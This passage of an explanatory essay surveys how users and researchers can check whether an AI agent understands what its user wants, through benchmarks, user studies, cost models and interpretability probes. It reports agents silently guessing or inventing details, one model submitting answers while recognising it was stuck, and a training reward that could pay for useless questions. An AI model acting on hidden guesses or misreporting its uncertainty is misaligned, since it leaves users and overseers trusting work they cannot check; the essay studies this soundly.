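Such lists do bring out disagreements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), three participants disagreed with assumptions the agent had listed and would have changed them. One of the three and a fourth participant also worried that a short or empty list was probably missing something. They were right to worry, because an agent can list only the assumptions it has noticed. Mara's agent may treat the discount as a fact about her and so leave it off the list.

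There is little evidence so far that better specifications lead to better results. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of recorded changes in the top-scoring third of projects and 20.4% in the bottom third, but other measures of bugs gave mixed results. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so better-staffed projects may write both better specifications and better code. Claudino and colleagues present the link between specifications and bugs only as a hypothesis to test.

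### Asking about cases that have not happened

Mara could also ask her agent what it would do if Harlow dropped the discount, or if another two-person supplier sent its first bill. She doesn't need to know anything about how the agent works to judge its answers, and no money moves if they are wrong. The best questions are about cases in which the possible reasons lead to different actions, as with the best tests. (Whether the agent would then do what it said is a separate matter.)

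The agent can also ask the user about such cases. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier tool, TiCoder, that writes test cases for code and asks the programmer whether each one matches their intent. A programmer who sees a concrete example may notice something they left out of the request.

The agent can also show the user contrasting results and let her choose. Mara's agent could draw up two payment calendars for the next quarter, one in which it pays Harlow early only when there is a discount and one in which it always pays early. She would pick the second without having to explain why. The method therefore suits knowledge that people cannot state, such as a master baker's sense of which loaf is better.

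However, the agent would not learn from her choice *why* she preferred that calendar, so it might still pay the next small supplier late. The method also depends on the agent considering both possibilities. If it never doubted that she wanted the discount, it might offer her two calendars based on that assumption.

### Examining the agent

A tester who has the right answers can grade an agent's explanations against them. Li, Wang and colleagues did this in *SWE-Clar* (October 2026) with agents that build software for clients. They based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. A simulated client, played by the model GPT-5.6 Luna, has the full requirements but reveals them only in answer to the agent's questions. Another copy of the model checks each reply before the agent sees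 it. The agent can ask any number of questions and decides when to stop.

Li and colleagues then start two separate runs from everything the agent has learned. In one, the agent builds the software, which has to pass every test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. There are 512 questions, about five per task. The agent can reread the files but can't ask the client anything more. A language model compares the agent's answers with reference answers and gives one point for a correct answer, half a point for one that is right but leaves out something important, and nothing for one that contradicts the requirements or has no substance.

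The runs have to be separate because the agent could use information from the exam questions when writing the software. For example, a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund implies that some of them don't.

The nine models tested scored between 71.8% and 87.5% on the exam and completed between 39% and 67% of the software tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best on both. Li and colleagues also gave two of the models the exam without letting them talk to the client. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.4% this way and 71.8% after asking questions, while GLM-5.3 Flash scored 35.1% and 73.2%. Agents can therefore guess correct explanations, just as they can guess correct actions, and a tester needs to measure how often they do.

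The agents usually stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. A wrong answer about one of the others may only mean that the agent never asked, so Li and colleagues looked separately at the requirements that the client *had* fully disclosed:

| Model | Answers wrong | Answers partly right | Requirements fully disclosed |
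|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | 10.4% | 212 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.9% | 4.7% | 172 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.0% | 14.9% | 201 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 2.4% | 249 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 261 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.9% | 2.8% | 247 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 198 |
| GLM-5.3 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 202 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 6.4% | 3.2% | 220 |

Even after the client had told them everything about a requirement, every model got some answers wrong (2.8% to 6.4%) and others only partly right (2.4% to 14.9%). Each model gave only 5 to 14 wrong answers, which is too few to rank the models on.

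Li and colleagues score acquiring information and understanding it separately because the two failures need different remedies. An agent that never asked about refunds should ask more questions, but one that asked, got a full answer and misunderstood it needs somebody to check its understanding, as in teach-back. A single exam score would not show which had happened. Subtracting one percentage from the other would not show it either, because agents sometimes work out from the files what the client never told them.

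An agent that gives a partly right answer may still have learned the whole requirement. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna explained how a filter should work but left out what should happen when nothing matches, and the software it wrote handled that case correctly. Across the nine models, the software passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, and for 34% to 68% of those it had got wrong. An agent's answers are therefore useful evidence of how it will act, but they can't replace testing its work.

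The exam has some weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra helped write the questions and then got the highest score, and GPT-5.6 Luna took the exam but also played the client and graded the answers. Two human reviewers did check the tasks for consistency. More importantly for Mara, the questions are about what the software should do, not why the client wants it. An agent could get full marks for saying that she pays Harlow within a week, even if it didn't know why.

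### Whether users read what they approve

All these methods depend on the user noticing when the agent's explanation is wrong. Mara may get a summary of twelve payments at the end of a long day, see "Harlow: within 7 days, early-payment discount", and approve it because the part she cares about is right.

The best evidence that people miss an agent's mistakes comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants could reread the full requirements at any time and knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5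 out of 5.

Participants who fixed the mistake had spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that Mara may be less likely to catch a mistake after a year of correct payments.

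Mara might do better than these participants because a sentence about a discount is easier to check than a page of code, but people also miss mistakes in plain language. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some users did not notice that the travel itinerary an agent chose conflicted with their instructions, even when they fully controlled the plan and its execution. Having the agent recheck its work may not help. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model had refined it, although they became no better at judging whether it was correct. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), the developers who most often asked an agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves.

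People may not realize how little they check. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study of medical residents who believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it only 2.5% of the time. After training, the rate rose to 53%.

An agent can deal with this by asking the user for decisions instead of approval. Kasibatla and colleagues tested the idea in April 2026 with 14 programmers, who each added one feature to a conference website using Claude Code and another using Aporia. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code mostly wrote a plan for the programmer to approve. Aporia asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and kept the answers in a list that the programmer could edit.

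Afterward, the programmers described from memory the rules their software followed, such as who could see which documents. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One participant didn't realize that the plan had been poor until filling in the survey, and said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

This study was small, and it measured the programmers' understanding of the software rather than the agent's understanding of the programmers. The same people used the same model in both conditions, so the difference in results probably came from how the tool presented its assumptions. Users made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, although they did not report that it was more work.

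The wording of the questions would matter too. One participant came to trust Aporia because its questions kept matching what they already thought. Such questions are easy to answer without thinking. If Mara's agent asked whether to keep paying Harlow within a week, she would say yes and the discount would never come up. If it asked whether to wait until day thirty to pay whenever Harlow offers no discount, she would have to stop and think.

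## The view that a good agent asks when it does not know

On this view, a good agent can tell what it knows from what it is guessing, and it asks the user when it would otherwise guess. Nobody should expect it to know its user completely, because no colleague does either. Neither test cases nor the agent's explanations can cover everything that Mara knows. One day a supplier will ask for cash or merge with a rival, and she won't have prepared for that. Her own wishes may change too.

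Suppose two agents each handle 100 decisions for Mara. The first knows what she would want in 90 of them and guesses in the other 10 without telling her. The second knows in only 60 and asks her about the other 40. Mara can't tell which 10 of the first agent's decisions to check. The second agent takes up more of her time, but it never acts on a wrong assumption, and it should need to ask less as it learns from her answers.

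Asking is also the only way to learn some details, such as Mara's reason for paying Harlow early. If her agent had asked, she would not have had to think of the right test or spot the wrong line in a plan.

To judge an agent by this standard, a tester can leave something out of a task and see whether the agent asks for it.

### Planting gaps in a task

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, using 300 tasks that leading models could already do. Half involve changing software and half writing an SQL database query. Trained annotators made three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps a value is missing, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit. Another 36% allow several readings, and 22% contain a contradiction, such as a question about schools in northern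 California that names southern ones.

The agent finds most gaps only as it works. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but not look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps in the SQL tasks, compared with 61% when it could do both. Similarly, the question about Harlow arises only once the agent has Mara's payment records and needs to explain them.

To rule out tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, Trinh and colleagues included only tasks that the models used for checking could pass at most 5% of the time without asking. To rule out tasks that were too hard, they also required at least one model to come close to 90% when given all the missing information. They rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. Rejecting these gaps makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out gaps like Mara's, where the default guess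 produces the right action for a year.

The agent sends its questions to a language model that has the list of gaps. If a question targets one of them, the model returns the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The score for asking combines two measures:

- *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about.
- *Precision* is the share of its questions that targeted a gap.

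The combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

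Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if at least one succeeded:

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
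| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3% and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 17.3%. These pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a typical database task only about 14% of the time (0.61^4). In three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, close to Claude's 39.3%. Recall, the share of gaps an agent finds, is therefore a better measure of whether it notices what it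 doesn't know.

The models also failed in different ways. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by cause. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and tended to act on wrong assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column that, according to the documentation, did not exist in the live database. Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 on average, but many were too broad to target specific missing information.

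Claude sometimes noticed that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Among database failures in which it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it did this in 9 of 20 when it had no way to ask and in 8 of 20 when it could ask. These numbers are small, but they show that an agent can recognize a gap without doing anything about it.

### Whether agents can learn to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. If *p* is the chance that a question will target a gap, the expected reward before the bonus is

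0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*)

which is positive whenever *p* is above 25%. The model could therefore profit from asking three useless questions for every useful one, which a busy user might find far too many.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Precision rose along with recall, so the gain did not come simply from asking more questions. A model trained on only one kind of task also improved on the other, which Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues take as evidence that it had learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty. However, every task in the test has at least three gaps, so the model may partly have learned to expect them. Testing on complete tasks, where the right number of questions is zero, would help separate the two explanations.

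Newer models do much better. On the December 5, 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and Grok 4.7 scored 76.0, which are too close together to rank. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be the percentage of tasks passed within three attempts. Some differ from the April results (Opus 4.6 had 24% then, over both kinds of task), so it is safer to compare models only within the leaderboard.

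A model that passes most of these tasks has probably obtained the missing information, since earlier models could rarely pass without it. But the ranking score doesn't show how many needless questions the model asked.

Whether an agent asks also depends on the program that runs the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial coding agents on the tasks in May 2026 and found that some discourage questions once the agent has started writing code. Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% of tasks with its usual settings. When its instructions said that it must ask or it would fail, it passed 53% and asked an average of 4.7 questions instead of 0.5. Similar changes raised the pass rate of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. It responded better to a rule against settling for answers that the existing code only implied. So if Mara's agent never asks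 her anything, the reason may be a line in its instructions rather than a belief that it knows her well.

### Asking only what the records do not settle

The agents in these tests had no history of the user to consult. Mara's agent does, and a question about something already in her files would waste her time. *iPrefBench* (October 2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to look and when to ask. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and receives a log of 3,051 past events in the life of an invented user, Jordan Avery. A language model plays Jordan and answers the agent's questions. (How well such a simulated user stands in for a person is a separate issue.)

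Each of the 130 tasks leaves out at least one detail. A missing detail is labeled *inferable* if the user's recorded history is enough to settle it, and *ask-only* if the agent has to ask. If Jordan says, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but only Jordan can supply the time and the number of guests. Where possible, reviewers chose ask-only values that differ from the app's defaults, so that an agent could not succeed by leaving them unchanged.

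The results, all in percent, separate carrying out an operation, such as making a reservation, from getting its details right:

| Agent | Operations carried out | Whole tasks correct | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 36.2 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
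| Kimi K3 | 85.8 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6 | 31.5 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6 | 30.0 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the operations but got fewer than half of the tasks entirely right. Like every other agent, it did worse on ask-only details than on inferable ones. The agents could ask questions without limit, but they sent the user at most 0.35 messages per task, while the tasks had an average of 0.89 ask-only details. Between 23% and 40% of their requests were repeated, irrelevant or about something they could have worked out from the log.

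Kimi K3 got 39.3% of ask-only details right but elicited only 15.9% of them. The two figures are averaged differently, so the gap between them is not necessarily due to lucky guessing. The 39.3% is an average over tasks, so a task with one ask-only detail counts as much as a task with four. The 15.9% pools the details from all tasks. If an agent asks about the single detail in one task and ignores all four in another, it has elicited 50% by the first method and 20% by the second.

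We can still estimate how much of the difference this could explain. The test has about 116 ask-only details, spread over 76 tasks, and Kimi elicited about 18 of them. If each of those 18 was the only ask-only detail in its task, and Kimi then got every one right, they would account for 18 of 76 tasks, or 24%. That leaves about 15 of Kimi's 39 points, which must have come from details it got right without asking. A test that scored only the results would have credited Kimi with knowing these details.

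### Silent guesses and wrong inferences

Reviewers went through the tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B had failed, 79 and 96 of them, and found four kinds of error about the user:

| | The agent did not notice that there was a choice | The agent noticed and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask-only detail** | *Silent default*: it books a trip for the dates that the app happened to show. | *Silent guess*: it orders a car for four for a ride "with friends", but the group has five people. |
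| **Inferable detail** | *Missed inference*: it books a restaurant table without choosing a seat, although the user always chooses one. | *Wrong inference*: it records a run as the user's "usual morning workout", but the user switched to cycling a month ago. |

At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Sonnet's failures and 84% of Qwen's. Qwen's reasoning often included the question "should I ask?" before it settled on a guess. These agents were told to work out open details from the log first, and to ask if a detail really mattered and they could not settle it with confidence. Those instructions left the agents to judge what mattered and how confident to be.

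Mara's reason for paying Harlow early is ask-only, but her agent thought it had inferred it correctly. This mistake falls between a silent guess and a wrong inference, and an agent that makes it has no reason to ask.

Telling an agent to look for gaps in its knowledge helps a good deal. In a further experiment, *iPrefBench* had the agent list, before each task, what it could not determine from the log and ask about it. Claude Sonnet 5 then elicited 85.0% of the ask-only details, up from 25.7%, and completed 53.8% of the tasks, up from 39.2%. It could evidently recognize most of the gaps but had not been looking for them. But it also asked more needless questions, and the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

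The agents also asked 2.3 times as many questions in tasks where they were blocked because the user's preferred option was unavailable. Mara can't count on this when a discount ends, because the invoice still arrives and nothing stops the agent from paying it.

An earlier test, *KnowU-Bench* (April 2026), found a similar weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model failed 48 of 86 phone tasks that depended on the user's preferences, and a manual review attributed 32 of these failures to insufficient clarification. In 13 others, the model satisfied only some of the user's preferences. It misidentified a preference only once. *KnowU-Bench* does not label which details the user's logs could have settled, so some of the 32 may have been failures to infer an answer from the logs rather than to ask for one.

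Asking more questions did not bring better results there either. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many as Sonnet 4.6 but completed 30% of the tasks, while Sonnet completed 44%. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge it. Mara would need to check whether the agent asks about things her records don't answer, and whether it uses her answers.

### How often agents ask in practice

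There is less evidence about agents in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines half a million sessions with Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic, which trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, takes this pattern as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

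Most of the stops had little to do with what users leave unsaid. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and clarified a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. In others, it asked for test results, a password or permission to go ahead.

Usage records also can't show how often the agent should have asked and didn't, because nobody deliberately left gaps in the information and counted them. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In at least some of these cases, the agent was presumably working on an assumption that a question would have exposed.

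### What a question costs

If questions were free, an agent could simply ask about everything. They take up the user's time, so a sensible agent compares the cost of a question with the harm it might prevent. In the simplest case, let *p* be the agent's confidence that its guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose that paying Harlow late would cause Mara $300 worth of trouble and that answering a question takes $3 worth of her time. The agent should then ask if there is more than a 1% chance that it is wrong. If it is choosing between two brands of staples and a mistake would cost her $2, it should never ask. (All of these figures are invented.)

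Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built agents that weigh questions in this way and tested them on four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Their method matched or beat the best alternatives, which had to be tuned by hand for each task.

So a sensible agent will sometimes guess without asking Mara, even though it knows it is guessing. If it doesn't ask about the staples, that doesn't mean it knows which brand she likes. The agent can still mark such guesses in its plan, where she can see them at a glance.

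The burden a question puts on the user is hard to measure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) measures it by length. The user sets a limit on how many words she is willing to read and write per message, and only words beyond the limit count as a burden. This discourages long questions, but a short one carries no penalty even if it interrupts her in the middle of a print run. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one.

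The problem grows when one person supervises several agents, because a needless question from one may delay an important question from another. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyze this with a mathematical model. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it can look for in the records or request from the person. Let *p* now be the chance that the records contain the information, and *α* the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

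*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

If *p* is 60% and *α* is 50%, for example, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. Each failure makes it more likely that the information isn't in the records, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

Wang and colleagues show that the right moment to ask depends on more than the agent's own uncertainty. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can carry on while it waits for the answer. No formula that ranks each agent's question separately can always find the best order, because that order depends on everything else that is waiting. Their method accounts for how each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to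 31% lower than under three standard rules.

The model assumes that the agent knows what it is missing and that a successful search always returns the right answer. Neither was true for Mara's agent. It searched her payment records, found the discount and stopped looking.

### When the agent is sure and wrong

The main objection to judging an agent by its questions is that an agent confident in a wrong belief sees no reason to ask. For example, if Mara's agent is 99.5% sure that she pays Harlow early for the discount, it calculates the expected loss from not asking as 0.5% of $300, or $1.50. A question costs $3, so it doesn't ask. If agents this sure are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is $60, and the same rule would have led the agent to ask had its confidence been accurate.

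The rule works only if the agent's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that the agent is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a small model that decides when to hand a task to a stronger one. It proves a limit on how much the small model can lose by deciding badly, and the limit depends on how well calibrated the model's confidence is. In simulations, the method failed when calibration was poor.

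Mara can estimate how much an agent's silence is worth in the same way as a passed test. Suppose that an agent with the knowledge it needs stays silent 95% of the time (again an invented figure). An agent without that knowledge stays silent whenever it fails to ask, and the shares of ask-only details elicited in *iPrefBench* give an idea of how often that happens:

| Agent | Ask-only details it asks about | Silence favors knowledge by |
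|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.9% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for gaps first | 85.0% | 6.3 to 1 |

Silence from the first three is very weak evidence that they know what the user wants. The last figure is more useful but somewhat too high, because an agent with that instruction also asks more needless questions, so it would stay silent less often when it did know. These rates come from phone tasks with one invented user, and an agent may be much worse at noticing the gap that matters to Mara. Neither *iPrefBench* nor the tests by Trinh and colleagues were designed to include cases like hers, in which the records seem to settle the matter but point to the wrong reason. A test of such cases would need a history that fits two reasons equally well, and would credit an agent for asking which one was right.

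Defenders of this view can reply that an agent can ask some questions regardless of how confident it is. If Mara had told her agent to check with her whenever a supplier changed its terms, it would have asked about Harlow on the day the discount ended. But she would have to decide in advance which changes call for a question, and she might not think to include a change in a supplier's ownership.

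## The view that one must look inside the agent

Tests, explanations and questions all depend on what an agent does or writes. Mara's agent pays Harlow on time, leaves the discount off its list of assumptions and asks no questions. An agent that knew her real reason could leave the same record. The two agents would differ only in what leads them to pay, so supporters of the fourth view want to examine that directly.

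If Mara knew which fact leads her agent to pay, she could predict what it will do when the discount ends. She would have almost no evidence of that from another year of payments on the same terms.

### Maha's map

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that no behavior can prove a system has a representation. A representation is an internal stand-in for something, such as a map of a town, that the system uses to decide what to do.

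In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work along a route she has memorized when her partner phones and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If we know only that she arrives home with the children, we cannot tell how she found the school. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. She may have tried every road until she found it. Or she may habitually turn right when lost, which in this town happens to lead to the school. Coming home without the children would not show that she lacked a map, because she could have had a perfect one and met a closed road.

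Mara's agent is like a driver with the right-turn habit. It gets to the right place as long as nobody changes the roads.

A defender of testing would reply that we should watch Maha on more trips. If we close a road or move her to another town, the habit will fail. Yetman accepts this, and accepts that success in new conditions can make one explanation very unlikely. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on the full range. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it could not just have been repeating games it had seen.

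The argument therefore shows only that the trips we have watched always leave some other explanation open. It doesn't show that watching is useless, although Mara has watched only one trip, repeatedly. Whether enough well-chosen actions could rule out every other explanation is a separate, partly mathematical question.

### Reading the memory file

The easiest part of an agent to inspect is the text it has saved about its user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had made about 80 users, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it for research.

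ChatGPT made 96% of the entries without any request to remember or forget something that the researchers could detect. Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a request. A language model classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, such as the user's goals, beliefs or fears. One sample entry recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions. So memory files do contain the kind of information Mara would want to check.

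Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. But an entry can be faithful to the record and still mislead. For example, "Mara pays Harlow in time for the discount" accurately describes her past payments.

Mara could correct that line in seconds if she found it, but she would first have to know it existed. Using exports from more than 1,200 users, Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that people can delete a memory only if they know to look for it. Deleting the conversation it came from does not necessarily delete the memory.

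The file also leaves out any assumption the agent never wrote down. The agent may infer from Mara's payments that she wants the discount, pay the invoice, and do the same next month without saving anything about it. The file also doesn't show how the agent will use what it did save. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how the programmer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to add a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a "Half Moon Bay" sign, and explained that Willison had mentioned being there before. Someone reading that fact in a memory file would not have predicted the sign.

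Mara can learn a little more by changing the file. If she deletes the line about discounts and the agent's payments change, the agent was relying on that line. If they don't change, the agent may have been ignoring the line, or it may be inferring the same thing again from her payment records.

### Probes and interventions

To go further, researchers have to look inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which change from one layer of the network to the next. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers.

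Yetman gives the example of a program that translates between English and French. To find out whether the program's first layer encodes the language of the input, a researcher feeds the program many sentences in both languages, records the layer's activations, and trains a probe to predict the language from those activations alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

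The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute things that the rest of the model cannot. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. You may get stuck on clues that a clever stranger can follow, but if a child can follow them, you surely can too.

Even a simple probe can be right for the wrong reason, just like Mara's agent. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, with good results. When they tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

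A more basic limitation is that information can be present in an agent's activations without affecting what the agent does. Mara's agent has read Harlow's invoice, so a probe would probably find the discount in its activations whatever the agent's reason for paying. If her files mention that Harlow is a two-person firm, a probe would probably find that too. Mara couldn't tell from either result which fact leads the agent to pay.

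To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations while the model is working and see whether its action changes. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT. With a probe, they could read from the activations whether each square held the model's own piece, its opponent's or none. They then altered the activations so that one piece changed owner. The model's next moves fitted the altered board even though the list of moves it had read was unchanged, so it must have been using its record of the board to choose them.

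Yetman combines these methods in a definition. An internal state represents a feature of the world if four conditions hold:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables behavior that holds up when conditions change slightly.
- The state plays a causal part in that behavior.

Probes provide evidence about the first two conditions and interventions about the last two. Their results can differ sharply. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), one pattern in the activations of the model Gemma was barely better than chance at telling true statements from false ones, scoring 0.596 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet changing the activations along that pattern still changed the model's answers, so a poor probe result doesn't prove that a model isn't using a pattern.

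### Reading a model's picture of its user

In 2024, researchers built a dashboard that showed people a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change those estimates. Some of the same researchers later found similar internal "user models" in several chatbots, as Chen, Wu and colleagues report in *What Kind of User Are You?*

The probes behind the dashboard were 94% to 98% accurate. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier using only short runs of text from the conversations, with no access to the chatbot's internals, scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these traits, so the text alone was enough to identify them. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the chatbot has an internal picture of the user.

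Garg's remedy is to compare each probe with a *floor*, the score that a simple reading of the text can reach, and a *ceiling*, the best score possible with all the information the model received. What counts is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some probes pass this check easily. One set was trained to recognize true statements about the sizes of numbers, then tested on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, while the text classifier, at 49%, was no better than chance. With a ceiling of 100%, the probes covered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap. Wording learned from one subject didn't help with the other, so the probes must have detected something more general.

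A probe should read what the model believes about its user, even if that belief is wrong, because the belief is what affects the model's behavior. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared their readings with the model's *revealed belief*, which they inferred from its answers to everyday questions. If the model answers "Where can I renew my driver's license?" with the address of an office in Tokyo, it evidently takes the user to live in Japan.

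Researchers trained a copy of a model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the original's activations. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B read real conversations between people and chatbots. The decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. Asking worked far worse with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which gave the right gender in 26% of cases when it could answer freely, compared with 47% for the decoder.

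Reading a model's activations is not enough. Choi and colleagues built a decoder that read a single middle layer and did about as well as one that read every layer. But when they adjusted the activations until the single-layer decoder's answer about the user changed, the model's behavior changed much less. The decoder that read every layer gave them better control over the model's behavior.

### Rewriting the picture

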